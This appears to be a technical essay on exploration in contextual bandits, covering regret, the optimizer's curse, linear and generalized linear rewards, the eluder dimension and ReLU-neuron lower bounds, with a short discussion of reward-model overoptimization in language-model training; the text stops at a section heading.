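# Learning by trial in huge action spaces: eluder dimension, decision-estimation coefficients and language models

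## How trial and error corrects a wrong reward estimate

In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly and finds out only how well its own choices did. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler who pulls one lever sees what that machine pays but not what the others would have paid. Researchers use the model for medical treatment, advertising, recommendation and training language models on scored responses.

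In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees some information, called the context, before it chooses an action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes the problem as a loop over T rounds. In round t, the learner sees a context xₜ, picks an action aₜ, and receives a reward for that action alone. For a system that answers prompts, the context is the prompt, an action is one complete response, and the reward is a score between 0 and 1 for the response the system sent. The system never finds out what any other response would have scored.

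The theory assumes that the score from a single trial, or reward query, equals f*(x, a), the true average reward of action a in context x, plus an error that averages out to zero. A human rater whose mood varies from day to day satisfies this assumption. It fails for a rater who reliably gives long answers an extra 0.2, whatever their quality, because averaging won't remove the 0.2.

The usual yardstick is regret, the total reward lost over T rounds compared with taking the best action every time:

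Regret = Σₜ ( maxₐ f*(xₜ, a) − f*(xₜ, aₜ) )

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### The highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose the system estimates the value of every response and sends the one with the highest estimate. That estimate will tend to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. For example, if three responses each have a true value of zero and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With a million such responses, it averages about 4.9. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, and economists who study auctions call it the winner's curse.

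If the errors are bounded, so is the bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) quotes a formula that Thrun and Schwartz derived in 1993. For errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the maximum over m actions overshoots by up to ε(m−1)/(m+1), ignoring any discount for delayed reward. This limit is ε/3 for two actions and almost ε for a million. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that an optimizer will find the places where a model errs upwards, even if the model is highly accurate on its training data.

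Overrating a response does no harm by itself, though. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimate and its true mean from the gap between that estimate and the best option's true mean. The two gaps differ by exactly the regret of the choice. Choosing a response that the system rates at 0.9 but that earns 0.7 adds no regret if 0.7 is the best available.

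When an overestimate leads the system to choose a response even though a better one was available, trying that response corrects the estimate. Suppose the system estimates a response's reward at 0.9, but its true reward is 0.4. The system sends the response, receives scores near 0.4, and lowers its estimate at the next fit, so another response ranks first. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this "corrective feedback" in *DisCor*. It is efficient because the learner gathers data only on errors that affect its choices, not on mistaken estimates of responses it would never send.

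This correction depends on the learner training on true rewards. Kumar and colleagues compared a bandit learner, which does so, with a learner that trains partly on its own predictions. Q-learning works the second way, valuing a step by the reward received plus the learner's own estimate of what will follow. For the bandit learner, more frequent visits were associated with falling error until it converged at around iteration 25. For the other learner, they were associated with rising error for long stretches of training. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the damage can be severe. They construct problems with 2^H states in which such a learner needs on the order of (1/γ)^H updates, even with every possible transition available as data. Here γ, a number below 1, is the discount on future reward, so the number of updates grows exponentially with H.

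A second problem, which also occurs with true rewards, is that a learner tries actions it overrates but not those it underrates. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of ½. The other is better on average, giving 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise. A greedy learner tries each once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far. With probability ¼, the better action gives 0 on its first trial. The learner then never tries it again and loses ¼ per round on average, for ever.

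One way to correct a wrong estimate is to pick a random action occasionally, which reduces regret to the order of K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, for K actions. An optimistic learner does better by choosing the action with the highest reward still compatible with the data. If it treats each action separately, it calculates that reward as the action's average score so far plus a margin that shrinks like 1/√n after n trials of the action.

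This works because, as long as the margins are wide enough, the best action's true reward is no higher than its upper bound, which is no higher than the chosen action's upper bound. The loss in any round is therefore at most the width of the chosen action's interval. Either the choice was good, or the interval was wide and the trial narrowed it. In effect, optimism deliberately turns every underestimate into an overestimate, because overestimates are the errors that trials correct.

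### A fixed scorer has nothing to correct it with

In much language-model training, the learner never observes the true reward. Developers fit a scoring model to human judgements, freeze it and train the language model against its scores. If the scoring model overrates a response, trying that response again returns the same inflated score. More trials improve the learner's predictions of the scores but leave its error about the true reward unchanged.

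Wrong reward estimates are a known problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) contrasts this with online learning, where an agent picks overestimated actions more often, collects data on them and so corrects its estimates. An offline agent has to extrapolate to actions missing from its dataset, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it receives no new rewards to correct its estimates.

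In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised against a learned scorer, the proxy, while a separate "gold" model stood in for the human raters. The gold score rose and then fell as optimisation went on. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

In a more recent case, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Rubric Dropout*) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, using a cheap language model as the judge and a fixed list of criteria for each prompt. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. On those questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined over the next 360 steps. On science questions,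 the drop from the peak was about 22 points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge is not ground truth either, so I take the result as good evidence but not proof. A constant bias in that judge could not make its score fall while the training judge's score rose, but errors that shift as the model changes might. Partly for that reason, the paper examines which criteria the training judge over-credits.

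How much can a frozen scorer deliver, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling. Let M be the number of pairwise human comparisons behind the scorer, and B the limit on how far training may move the model from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. Let σ be the spread of true rewards and p the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. Then the gain in true reward is at most

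σ √( 2 · min( B, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Once B exceeds the logarithm, the ceiling rises only with more comparisons, not with further optimisation, and it rises very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data term by a little under 40% when p is 1. The proof treats the true rewards of different responses as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real scorers do generalise to other responses, but the predicted shape still closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the human raters.

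Developers can partly restore true feedback by collecting new judgements of the model's current outputs and refitting the scorer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated refitting slows the divergence between proxy and true reward, but each round helps less than the last.

### Without structure, every action needs its own trials

True rewards correct the learner's estimates for the actions it tries. Whether they also correct its estimates for untried actions depends on how the learner assumes the rewards of different actions are related. The function class F is the set of reward functions that the learner considers possible, and realizability is the assumption that the true reward function f* belongs to F.

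Foster and Rakhlin show how optimism uses such a class when F is finite. After each round, the learner finds the function with the smallest squared error on the scores so far and keeps every function whose error is within 8 log(|F|/δ) of that minimum. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never discards f*. It then takes the action with the highest reward under any remaining function. The guarantee requires realizability, meaning that F contains f*. This is a strong assumption for something as messy as the quality of a written answer.

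The least helpful class contains every possible assignment of rewards to the K actions, so scoring one response gives no information about any other. Foster and Rakhlin prove that optimism then has regret of at most the order of √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, and that every algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some problem. A rough calculation gives the same rate. If T trials are spread evenly over K actions, each action gets T/K trials, which leaves an uncertainty of about √(K/T) in its reward. Losing that much in each of T rounds adds up to √(KT). When there are more actions than rounds, √(KT) exceeds T, the most a learner could lose, so the upper bound is vacuous.

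After T trials with K actions, the average loss per trial is about √(K/T), so reducing it to ε takes about K/ε² trials. For a million actions and ε = 0.1, that is 10^8 trials.

The required number of trials scales the same way even if the learner may experiment freely and only has to name a good action at the end. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016) proves that for any algorithm there is a problem in which one action beats all the others by ε, and the algorithm names the wrong one with probability at least 1/3 unless it has made K/(70ε²) trials. (*Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) credits Mannor and Tsitsiklis with the first lower bound of this type, in 2004.) Because of the 70, the guaranteed minimum for a million actions and a gap of 0.1 is only about 1.4 million trials, but it still grows tenfold with ten times the actions and fourfold when ε is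 halved. A direct calculation also suggests the figure of 10^8. A score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average of 100 scores is uncertain by up to 0.05, half of the gap that the learner has to detect, and 100 trials for each of a million actions makes 10^8 trials.

Noise explains the factor 1/ε² but not the factor K. Even if scores were exact and only one of the K responses earned any reward, a learner with no other clue would try about half of them on average before finding it.

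Contexts make the problem harder. A system that ran a separate bandit for each of N prompts would have regret of order √(KNT), again up to a logarithm, and most real prompts appear only once. Practical methods therefore have to share information. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes contextual bandits with around a million actions as a major statistical and computational challenge. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, calls it prohibitive to explore thousands or millions of actions independently, so he links them through a small number of shared hidden factors, such as the categories in a product catalogue. His regret bound depends on an effective number of actions, which can be far smaller than K if the hidden factors explain the rewards.

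### How many responses a language model has to choose from

A language model's action space is far larger than a catalogue of a million items. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a typical vocabulary has 50,000 of them. A response of 20 tokens, about one sentence, is one of 50,000^20 possible sequences, or roughly 10^94. At ε = 0.1, the formula K/ε² gives roughly 10^96 trials.

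Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^60 were readable, there would still be 10^34 possible versions of a single sentence in reply to a single prompt.

Trial and error on a language model can therefore work only if the number of trials depends on something much smaller than K. That might be the number of features that determine the reward, the eluder dimension (how long a function can agree with everything seen so far and still be wrong about the next action), or coverage (the probability that the model gives to good responses before reward training). Which of these can replace K, and under what assumptions about the reward?

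## Linear rewards: a million actions with ten features

The simplest quantity that can replace K is a number of features. Suppose a website recommends one of a million articles to each visitor, and ten numbers describe every article: its length, its age, its reading level and so on. Write φ(a) for the list of ten numbers that belongs to article a. The reward is linear if it is a weighted sum of those numbers,

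f*(a) = θ·φ(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + … + θ₁₀φ₁₀(a)

with the same ten weights θ for every article. The learner knows the features and has to find the weights. In practice, Foster and Rakhlin note, features come from knowledge of the field or from a neural network that someone trained beforehand. The theory only needs them to be known and fixed. To set the scale, it also assumes that φ(a) and θ, as vectors, have length at most 1. Where there is a context, φ(x, a) takes the place of φ(a) and the rest stays the same.

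### Ten trials for a million rewards

Suppose that ten of the articles have coordinate vectors as their features: (1, 0, …, 0), then (0, 1, 0, …, 0), and so on. If scores are exact, a trial of the article with features (1, 0, …, 0) returns θ₁, a trial of the next returns θ₂, and after ten trials the learner has all ten weights. It can then calculate the rewards of the other 999,990 articles without trying any of them. If θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 0.3, for instance, an article with features (0.6, 0.8, 0, …, 0) earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.54. If the learner had rated that article at 0.9, ten trials of other articles would have corrected the mistake. (If rewards are only approximately linear, the ten trials no longer fix the rest.)

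Coordinate vectors just make the arithmetic easy. With exact scores, any ten feature vectors work as long as none is a weighted sum of the others. With noisy scores, how different the vectors are also matters. Suppose there are two features and the learner tries the actions (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14). It has to work out θ₂ from the small difference between two nearly equal rewards, and the error in θ₂ is about ten times the error in a single score.

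To deal with noise, the learner repeats each trial and averages the results. After n trials of each of the d coordinate articles, the error in each weight is about 1/√n, ignoring the size of the noise. For an article picked in advance, these errors partly cancel, and the error in its estimated reward is also about 1/√n. But the learner picks the article with the highest of a million estimates, and that article's features may well line up with the errors in the weights. The error is then about √(d/n). This is the optimizer's curse again, but now the number of features limits it. Keeping √(d/n) down to ε takes n = d/ε² trials of each coordinate article, or d²/ε² in total. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10^4 trials, compared with 10^8 for a million unrelated actions.

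Regret bounds lead to the same two figures. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) analyses a learner that draws a reward function at random, according to its probability given the scores so far, and takes the best action under that function. Averaged over the reward functions that might be true, the learner's regret is at most of order √(KT) for K unrelated actions and d√T for linear rewards, up to logarithms. In the linear case, an average loss of ε therefore takes d²/ε² trials.

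Both figures leave out large constants and logarithms. With these included, the paper's bound for a million unrelated actions guarantees an average loss of 0.1 only after about 2.6 × 10^11 trials, so 10^4 is not a forecast for a real catalogue. The comparison shows how the number of trials grows. Ten times as many articles require ten times as many trials if their rewards are unrelated, but no additional trials if the rewards are linear in the same ten features. Doubling the number of features quadruples the number of trials.

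The number of trials falls further if most features turn out not to matter. When only s of the d weights are nonzero, *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* gives a regret bound of order √(sdT), which corresponds to sd/ε² trials, or 3,000 if three of the ten features matter.

Linearity reduces the number of trials only when d is small. Foster and Rakhlin point out that a problem with unrelated actions is also linear if each action gets its own feature, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for all others. Then d = K, and each trial reveals one weight that no other action uses. The linear formula even overestimates the number of trials in this case, giving K²/ε² when K/ε² are enough.

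### The learner does not have to plan its experiments

Nobody has to pick out ten suitable articles beforehand. LinUCB, the linear version of optimism, finds its own way by rating each action at

θ̂·φ(a) + c·√( φ(a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(a) ),  where Σ = I + the sum of φ(aᵢ)φ(aᵢ)ᵀ over past trials

Here θ̂ is the least-squares estimate of the weights, and c scales the margins. The matrix Σ records how much the learner has explored each direction in feature space. After n trials of each coordinate article, Σ is (n+1) times the identity matrix I, and the margin of every article has shrunk by a factor of √(n+1), whether or not the learner has tried it. After n trials of only the article (1, 0, …, 0), the margin of the article (0.6, 0.8, 0, …, 0) is c·√(0.36/(n+1) + 0.64), which never falls below 0.8c because the learner has not explored the second feature. That article therefore keeps a high rating until the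 learner tries something with a sizeable second feature.

Foster and Rakhlin prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of LinUCB is at most a constant times

√( d · T · log(1 + T/d) · [ d log(1+T) + log(1/δ) + 1 ] )

which is d√T up to logarithms. The number of actions doesn't appear, and neither does the number of contexts.

The factor d occurs twice. The d in front is the number of directions the learner has to explore. The d in square brackets comes from the number of weight vectors the learner has to tell apart. About (1 + 2/ε)^d weight vectors are enough to come within ε of every possible one, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to d.

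### The eluder dimension

Counting directions works for linear rewards but not for function classes in general. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, proposed a replacement that works for any class, called the eluder dimension. They imagine a politician who wants to hide her true position from reporters, but each statement she makes must tell them something that doesn't clearly follow from her earlier ones. The eluder dimension corresponds to the number of statements she can make before the reporters work out her position.

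For the formal definition, take the true reward function f* and a scale ε > 0. Consider a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₘ such that, for every position i, the function class F contains a function fᵢ with

Σ_{j<i} ( fᵢ(aⱼ) − f*(aⱼ) )² ≤ ε²  and  | fᵢ(aᵢ) − f*(aᵢ) | > ε

In words, fᵢ has a total squared error of at most ε² on the earlier actions but is wrong by more than ε on the next one. The eluder dimension Edim(F, ε) is the length of the longest such sequence over all scales ε′ ≥ ε and all choices of f* in F. Russo and Van Roy's original definition compares any two functions in F, rather than one function with f*. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* that the version given here is never larger than the original.

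For each action in the sequence, a learner could have fitted all the earlier results and still be badly wrong about that action. The eluder dimension is the largest number of times this can happen, whatever the order of trials.

In the linear case with exact fits, an action can surprise the learner only if its feature vector is not a weighted sum of earlier ones, so there are at most d surprises. Allowing errors of size ε adds a logarithm, as an example with one feature shows. Suppose the feature's true weight is 0, other weights up to 1 are possible, and ε = 0.1. Take actions whose feature values lie just above 0.1, 0.1, 0.14, 0.2, 0.28, 0.4, 0.57 and 0.8. Each value's square is larger than the sum of all the squares before it, so some weight always keeps the total error on the earlier actions within the limit but gives an error above 0.1 on the next. That makes eight surprises, and a ninth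 would need a feature value above 1. Halving ε allows two more. A learner that began with an action of feature value 1 would have only one surprise, but the definition counts the worst order.

Linear rewards with d features have an eluder dimension of at most order d log(1/ε). Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, give a version of this bound with explicit constants. For ten features and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 340, whereas the eluder dimension for a million unrelated actions can be a million. They also show that the eluder dimension is at most of order d², up to logarithms, when the reward is a quadratic function of the features, so that pairs of features matter as well as single ones.

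Standard measures from statistics can understate how hard it is to find the best action. Russo and Van Roy give an example in which exactly one of n actions earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the usual measure of how much data a classifier needs, is 1 for this class. That is right for prediction, because predicting 0 for every action is wrong for only one action in n. But to earn the reward, the learner has to find that one action, so being right about typical actions is of little use, and the eluder dimension is of order n.

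The eluder dimension can overstate a problem's difficulty because it assumes the worst order of actions. Li and colleagues give the example of n actions in a row, where the reward is 0 up to some unknown point and 1 from there on. If the reward is actually 0 everywhere, a learner that tries the actions from left to right can expect a 1 at every step and be wrong n times, so the eluder dimension is n. Trying the last action first would show in one trial that every reward is 0.

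### The generalized UCB algorithm

The previous section's optimistic method for a finite class F is called generalized UCB (upper confidence bound). In each round, the learner makes a least-squares fit and forms a confidence set of every function whose squared error is within β² = 8 log(|F|/δ) of the minimum. It then takes the action with the highest reward under any function in that set.

Keeping only the close fits discards functions that are wrong about the actions the learner has tried. On any one trial, the squared error of a function f exceeds that of f* by (f(a) − f*(a))² on average, because the noise cancels out. A function that differs from f* on the tried actions therefore builds up excess error until the learner drops it. Foster and Rakhlin show that, with high probability, every remaining function satisfies

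Σ_{i<t} ( f(aᵢ) − f*(aᵢ) )² ≤ 4β²

in every round t. For a finite class, this limit doesn't grow with the number of trials, so the average disagreement on tried actions shrinks towards zero.

That alone does not limit regret, because the inequality covers only the actions the learner has already taken, while regret depends on the action it takes next. In the example with one rewarding action among n, the remaining functions all predict the same reward for every past action but not for the next one. The eluder dimension limits how often this can happen.

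The optimistic choice can be very hard to compute because it involves searching over all actions and all remaining functions together. For linear rewards, the LinUCB formula gives each action's upper bound directly, which leaves only the search over actions. Russo and Van Roy's analysis also covers posterior sampling, which avoids the joint search because the learner draws one function and then only has to find the best action under it.

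### Why the surprises run out

As long as f* stays in the confidence set, the loss in a round is again at most the width of the chosen action's interval, here the largest amount by which any remaining function exceeds f* at that action. Call a round wide if this width is more than α. The central lemma, due to Russo and Van Roy, limits the number of wide rounds, in whatever order the learner takes its actions:

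number of wide rounds ≤ ( β²/α² + 1 ) · Edim(F, α)

In the lemma, β² stands for the total squared disagreement with f* that a remaining function may have on past trials. (For generalized UCB, that is four times the margin of 8 log(|F|/δ).)

In the proof, an action depends on a group of earlier trials if every function whose squared differences from f* on those trials sum to at most α² also differs from f* by at most α at that action.

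In a wide round, some remaining function f is wrong by more than α at the chosen action. If that action depends on a group of earlier trials, f's squared errors on that group add up to more than α². If it depends on several groups with no trials in common, the same holds for each group. But f's squared errors on all past trials add up to at most β², so the action depends on at most β²/α² such groups.

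Let N be the smallest whole number above β²/α². No action from a wide round can depend on N groups, so we can sort these actions into N groups, one at a time, always putting an action into a group that it does not depend on. Within each group, every action is then one on which some function can be wrong after fitting all the earlier ones. The eluder dimension limits the length of such a sequence, so no group can hold more than Edim(F, α) actions. The number of wide rounds is therefore at most N · Edim(F, α), where N is at most β²/α² + 1.

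To get from this count to regret, list the widths from largest to smallest. If the k-th largest width is w, then at least k rounds are about that wide, and the lemma gives k ≤ 2β² · Edim/w², using the fact that w is at most 1 and β² at least 1. Rearranged, this is

w ≤ β · √( 2 · Edim / k )

The k-th largest width therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√k. Since 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T is at most 2√T, the widths add up to at most 2β√(2 · Edim · T). The lemma is only useful down to some smallest width ε, but the rounds below it lose at most εT between them, which is √T if ε = 1/√T. As β² is a constant times log(|F|/δ), the result is

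Regret ≲ √( Edim(F, 1/√T) · T · log(|F|/δ) )

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant". For an average loss of ε, the learner thus needs about Edim · log|F| / ε² trials. With linear rewards, Edim and log|F| are each about d, apart from logarithms, which gives d²/ε² once more. For infinite classes, Russo and Van Roy replace |F| with the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class closely.

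Neither factor alone determines how many trials learning takes. In the example with one rewarding action among a million, log|F| is only about 14, but finding that action takes on the order of a million trials.

The constants in the lemma are large. With ten features, 21^10 possible weight vectors (enough that any other vector is within 0.1 of one of them), δ = 0.05, α = 0.1 and Osband and Van Roy's figure for the eluder dimension, the upper bound is about 36 million wide rounds. This bound holds even for the worst order of actions, so a learner may well have far fewer.

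The sorted list of widths also helps explain a result in *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) about learners that sample instead of maximising. Such a learner aims to draw actions from a starting distribution reweighted towards high rewards, as language-model training does when it penalises the model for moving away from its pre-trained version. The regret relative to that target depends on squared widths. If the k-th largest width falls like 1/√k, its square falls like 1/k, and summing 1/k over T rounds gives only about log T, compared with √T for ordinary regret. The logarithmic bound holds for a fixed strength of reweighting, and it takes more rounds to improve on the √T bound when the target favours the best actions more sharply.

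### When the link function flattens

Many rewards are probabilities, such as the chance that a reader clicks on an article. They have to stay between 0 and 1, but a weighted sum of features can fall outside that range. A generalized linear model therefore passes the sum through an increasing function g, called the link function, so that f(a) = g(θ·φ(a)). The most common choice is the logistic curve g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is steep in the middle and levels off towards 0 and 1.

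If the slope of g lies between μ and L over the whole range of weighted sums, then

Edim(F, ε) ≲ (L²/μ²) · d log(1/ε)

and the regret is of order (L/μ)√(dT log|F|), up to a further logarithm. For a straight line, L = μ and the linear result returns.

The ratio L/μ measures how much an error can grow between one action and another. Suppose the learner has tried only actions in a flat part of the curve, where the slope is μ. If two weight vectors give weighted sums that differ by 0.1 there, their rewards differ by only 0.1μ, which is hard to detect in noisy scores. On an action in the steep part, where the slope is L, the same difference of 0.1 changes the reward by 0.1L, which is L/μ times as much. The eluder dimension contains the square of this ratio because the learner has to average away the noise, and detecting a difference that is L/μ times smaller takes (L/μ)² times as many trials.

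*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* describes an earlier analysis of this case, in which the learner had to start by trying d linearly independent actions, much like the ten coordinate articles. The paper's own bound, based on the eluder dimension, is stronger and doesn't require this initial phase.

For the logistic curve, the factor grows quickly as the range of weighted sums widens. If the sums range from −5 to 5, the slope is 0.25 in the middle and about 0.0066 at the ends. The ratio is 38, and its square is about 1,400. If the sums range from −10 to 10, the square is about 30 million. With ten features, the bound is at least of order 300 million. But the eluder dimension never exceeds the number of actions, so for a catalogue of a million articles the bound is no better than treating the articles as unrelated.

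If g is flat anywhere, μ is 0 and the bound is infinite. The eluder dimension itself can also be very large in this case. Li and colleagues prove that it can be exponential in d for the ReLU function, which is flat for all negative inputs. They also prove that some classes have eluder dimension d even though any generalized linear model that represents them, whatever its increasing link function, needs exponentially many features.

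### The localised eluder dimension

A flat stretch of the curve can also make learning easier, which the standard analysis doesn't account for. Suppose the loss is 1 when a response fails and 0 when it works, and the best response fails with probability η. If η is tiny, the best response's loss is nearly always 0, and its variance is at most η. We can then hope for regret of order √(ηT) instead of √T, called a first-order or small-loss bound. With a failure rate of one in 150, the learner would need 150 times fewer trials to reach the same average regret.

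In a logistic model whose weighted sums go down to −S, the lowest possible failure rate is about e^(−S), or one in 150 for S = 5. The slope of the curve at that point is also about e^(−S). Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) show in *Eluder dimension* that the effects of these two quantities on the regret bound cancel. The small failure rate puts a factor of e^(−S) under the square root, but the usual estimate of the eluder dimension contributes the inverse of the smallest slope, about e^S. According to the paper, several earlier results that were meant to be small-cost bounds contain this inverse slope as a hidden factor.

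A more careful calculation of the same eluder dimension would not remove the exponential. Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that for logistic models it can be at least

(d−1)/(4b) · exp(b/4300)

where b is the smaller of d − 1 and S rounded down. The 4300 makes this a statement about very large problems. With ten features, the expression is less than 1, so it gives no information. And where both S and d are large, a factor of exp(S/4300) is still much too small to cancel e^(−S). The theorem shows that the dimension really can grow exponentially with S, but not that the whole benefit of a small failure rate has to disappear.

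The ordinary eluder dimension takes the largest count of surprises over all scales from ε upwards, including scales at which the functions are far from the truth. The paper instead uses a localised eluder dimension, which counts surprises only up to a maximum scale and so includes only functions near the truth. Bakhtiari and colleagues measure distance from the truth by the extra prediction loss that a function incurs. For a function near the truth, the slope of the curve at each action is nearly the true slope, so a small error on one action can't mask a large error on another. With a maximum scale of order e^(−S), the localised dimension of a logistic model is at most of order d log(1 + S²/ε), without the exponential factor.

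Surprises above the ceiling still happen, and the proof counts them separately. Their number depends on e^S but grows only logarithmically with T. The resulting regret is of order

d√(ηT) + d²·e^S

leaving out logarithms and powers of S. The part that grows with √T now has the full benefit of a small η, and it nearly matches a known lower bound for logistic bandits. The algorithm has the same steps as generalized UCB, with the highest reward replaced by the lowest cost. However, it measures fit by log-loss, which heavily penalises a confident prediction that turns out wrong. Squared error won't do here, because an earlier theorem shows that it cannot lead to small-cost bounds.

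For d = 10, S = 5 and η = e^(−5), the term d²·e^S stays larger than d√(ηT) for about 3 × 10^8 trials, so the guarantee shows the benefit of a low failure rate only in very long runs.

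## A single ReLU neuron: few parameters, exponentially many trials

When the link function is flat over part of its range, the regret bound from the previous section becomes infinite. An infinite upper bound does not tell us whether learning is actually slow, but for one very simple reward function it is. The function is a single neuron of the kind that makes up many neural networks. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the offset, and replaces any negative result with 0. That last step, max(0, z), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with the reward

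f*(a) = max(0, θ·a − 0.9)

where the action a and the weights θ are both vectors of length 1 with d coordinates. The learner knows the offset of −0.9 and has to find θ, so it has d numbers to learn, just as in the linear case.

When θ and a have length 1, θ·a is the cosine of the angle between them. The reward is therefore 0 unless a lies within about 26 degrees of θ, and the best action, a = θ, earns 0.1. With two coordinates the problem is easy, because a random action earns a nonzero reward one time in seven. With ten coordinates, that happens once in about 12,500 trials, and with twenty, once in about 70 million.

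### Each trial rules out at most one candidate

Random trials are slow, and a cleverer learner can't do better. To show this, we look for many candidates for θ whose reward regions do not overlap.

If two candidates θ and θ′ have an inner product of at most 1/2, which puts them at least 60 degrees apart, no action earns a reward under both. If some action a did, θ·a and θ′·a would both exceed 0.9, so (θ + θ′)·a would exceed 1.8. But a is a unit vector, so (θ + θ′)·a is at most the length of θ + θ′, which is √(2 + 2θ·θ′) ≤ √3, or about 1.73.

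We still need to count how many such candidates fit into d dimensions. Suppose we draw N unit vectors at random. A given pair has an inner product above 1/2 with probability at most e^(−d/8), and there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that are too close is less than N²·e^(−d/8)/2. For N = e^(d/16), this bound is 1/2. Since the expected number is below 1, at least one draw contains no such pair. With d = 320, N is about 5 × 10^8. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) uses the same method to find large sets of nearly perpendicular vectors.

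This count is conservative. We can instead add candidates one at a time, choosing each new one more than 60 degrees from every existing candidate. The vectors within 60 degrees of a given candidate cover at most a fraction e^(−d/8) of the sphere, so we can fit at least e^(d/8) candidates, or about 2 × 10^17 for d = 320.

Even if scores are exact and the learner knows that θ is one of the 5 × 10^8 candidates, each trial that returns 0 rules out at most one of them. Adapting to earlier results doesn't help, because every result before the first reward is 0, whichever candidate is the true one. If all candidates are equally likely, the learner needs about 240 million trials on average to find any reward. It loses 0.1, the maximum reward, on each trial before that.

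Finding the reward region is the only step that takes exponentially many trials. Inside it, the reward is θ·a − 0.9, which is linear, so d suitable trials close together determine all the weights.

As in the earlier example with one rewarding action among a million, the logarithm of the number of candidates is small, here only 20. A formula with 320 parameters can describe hundreds of millions of separate possibilities. The difficulty would remain without the ReLU's sharp corner, since squaring the function makes it smooth and leaves it equal to 0 in the same places.

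Dong and colleagues claim that, for a general threshold 1 − ε, finding the best action takes at least on the order of ε^(−(d−2)) trials. That exponent looks about twice as large as it should be. The proof treats any two directions at distance ε as having separate reward regions. But with ε = 0.1, two directions at distance 0.1 have an inner product of 0.995, far above the threshold of 0.9, so their regions overlap. The regions are about √ε wide, which gives an exponent of about d/2, so the number of trials is still exponential in d.

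### Settling for a local maximum

Since no learner can be guaranteed to find the best action, Dong and colleagues aim only for a local maximum, an action that no small change would improve. Their algorithm, ViOlin, fits a model of the reward and takes the action that the model rates highest. Unlike a greedy learner's model, this one must match the slope and curvature of the true reward as well as its value. To measure the slope in a random direction u, the learner tries the actions a and a + αu for a tiny α, and divides the difference in reward by α. Measuring the curvature takes four such trials.

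If the current action is not near a local maximum, a model with the right slope and curvature will predict that some nearby action is better, so the learner moves. For typical function classes, regret compared with the worst approximate local maximum grows like T^(3/4). This regret depends on the complexity of the reward functions, not on the number of coordinates in an action. In some problems, such as those with a logistic curve, every local maximum is also the best action, so the algorithm finds the best action.

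The method needs exact scores, because dividing by a tiny α would magnify any noise. Dong and colleagues prove that some dependence on dimension is unavoidable with noisy scores. Even with only d candidate reward functions, all linear, finding a local maximum can take on the order of d trials.

The guarantee is useless for the ReLU neuron itself. Where the reward is flat, its slope and curvature are both 0, so every action there counts as a local maximum, and a learner that never earns any reward still satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee becomes useful when the reward slopes upwards somewhere the learner can reach.

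Dong and colleagues give an example with such a slope, which also shows how optimism can go wrong. The learner considers all rewards of the form

(1/64)·θ₁·a + α·max(0, θ₂·a − 31/32)

with α between 0 and 1. The first part is an ordinary linear reward, worth at most 1/64. The second is a narrow spike in an unknown direction θ₂, worth up to 1/32. Suppose that α is actually 0, so there is no spike. An optimistic learner keeps trying directions in which a spike is still possible, since a spike would be worth twice as much as the best linear reward, and each trial excludes only a small patch of the sphere. The paper proves that the search can take order 2^d trials, although the true reward is linear.

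No other learner could rule out the spike faster than the optimistic learner, so its behavior isn't simply a mistake. A learner that climbs the linear slope and stays there does well if there is no spike but misses most of the available reward if there is one. The choice between them depends on how plausible spikes are, which the function class alone doesn't determine.

### A large eluder dimension is a failed guarantee, not a proof of hardness

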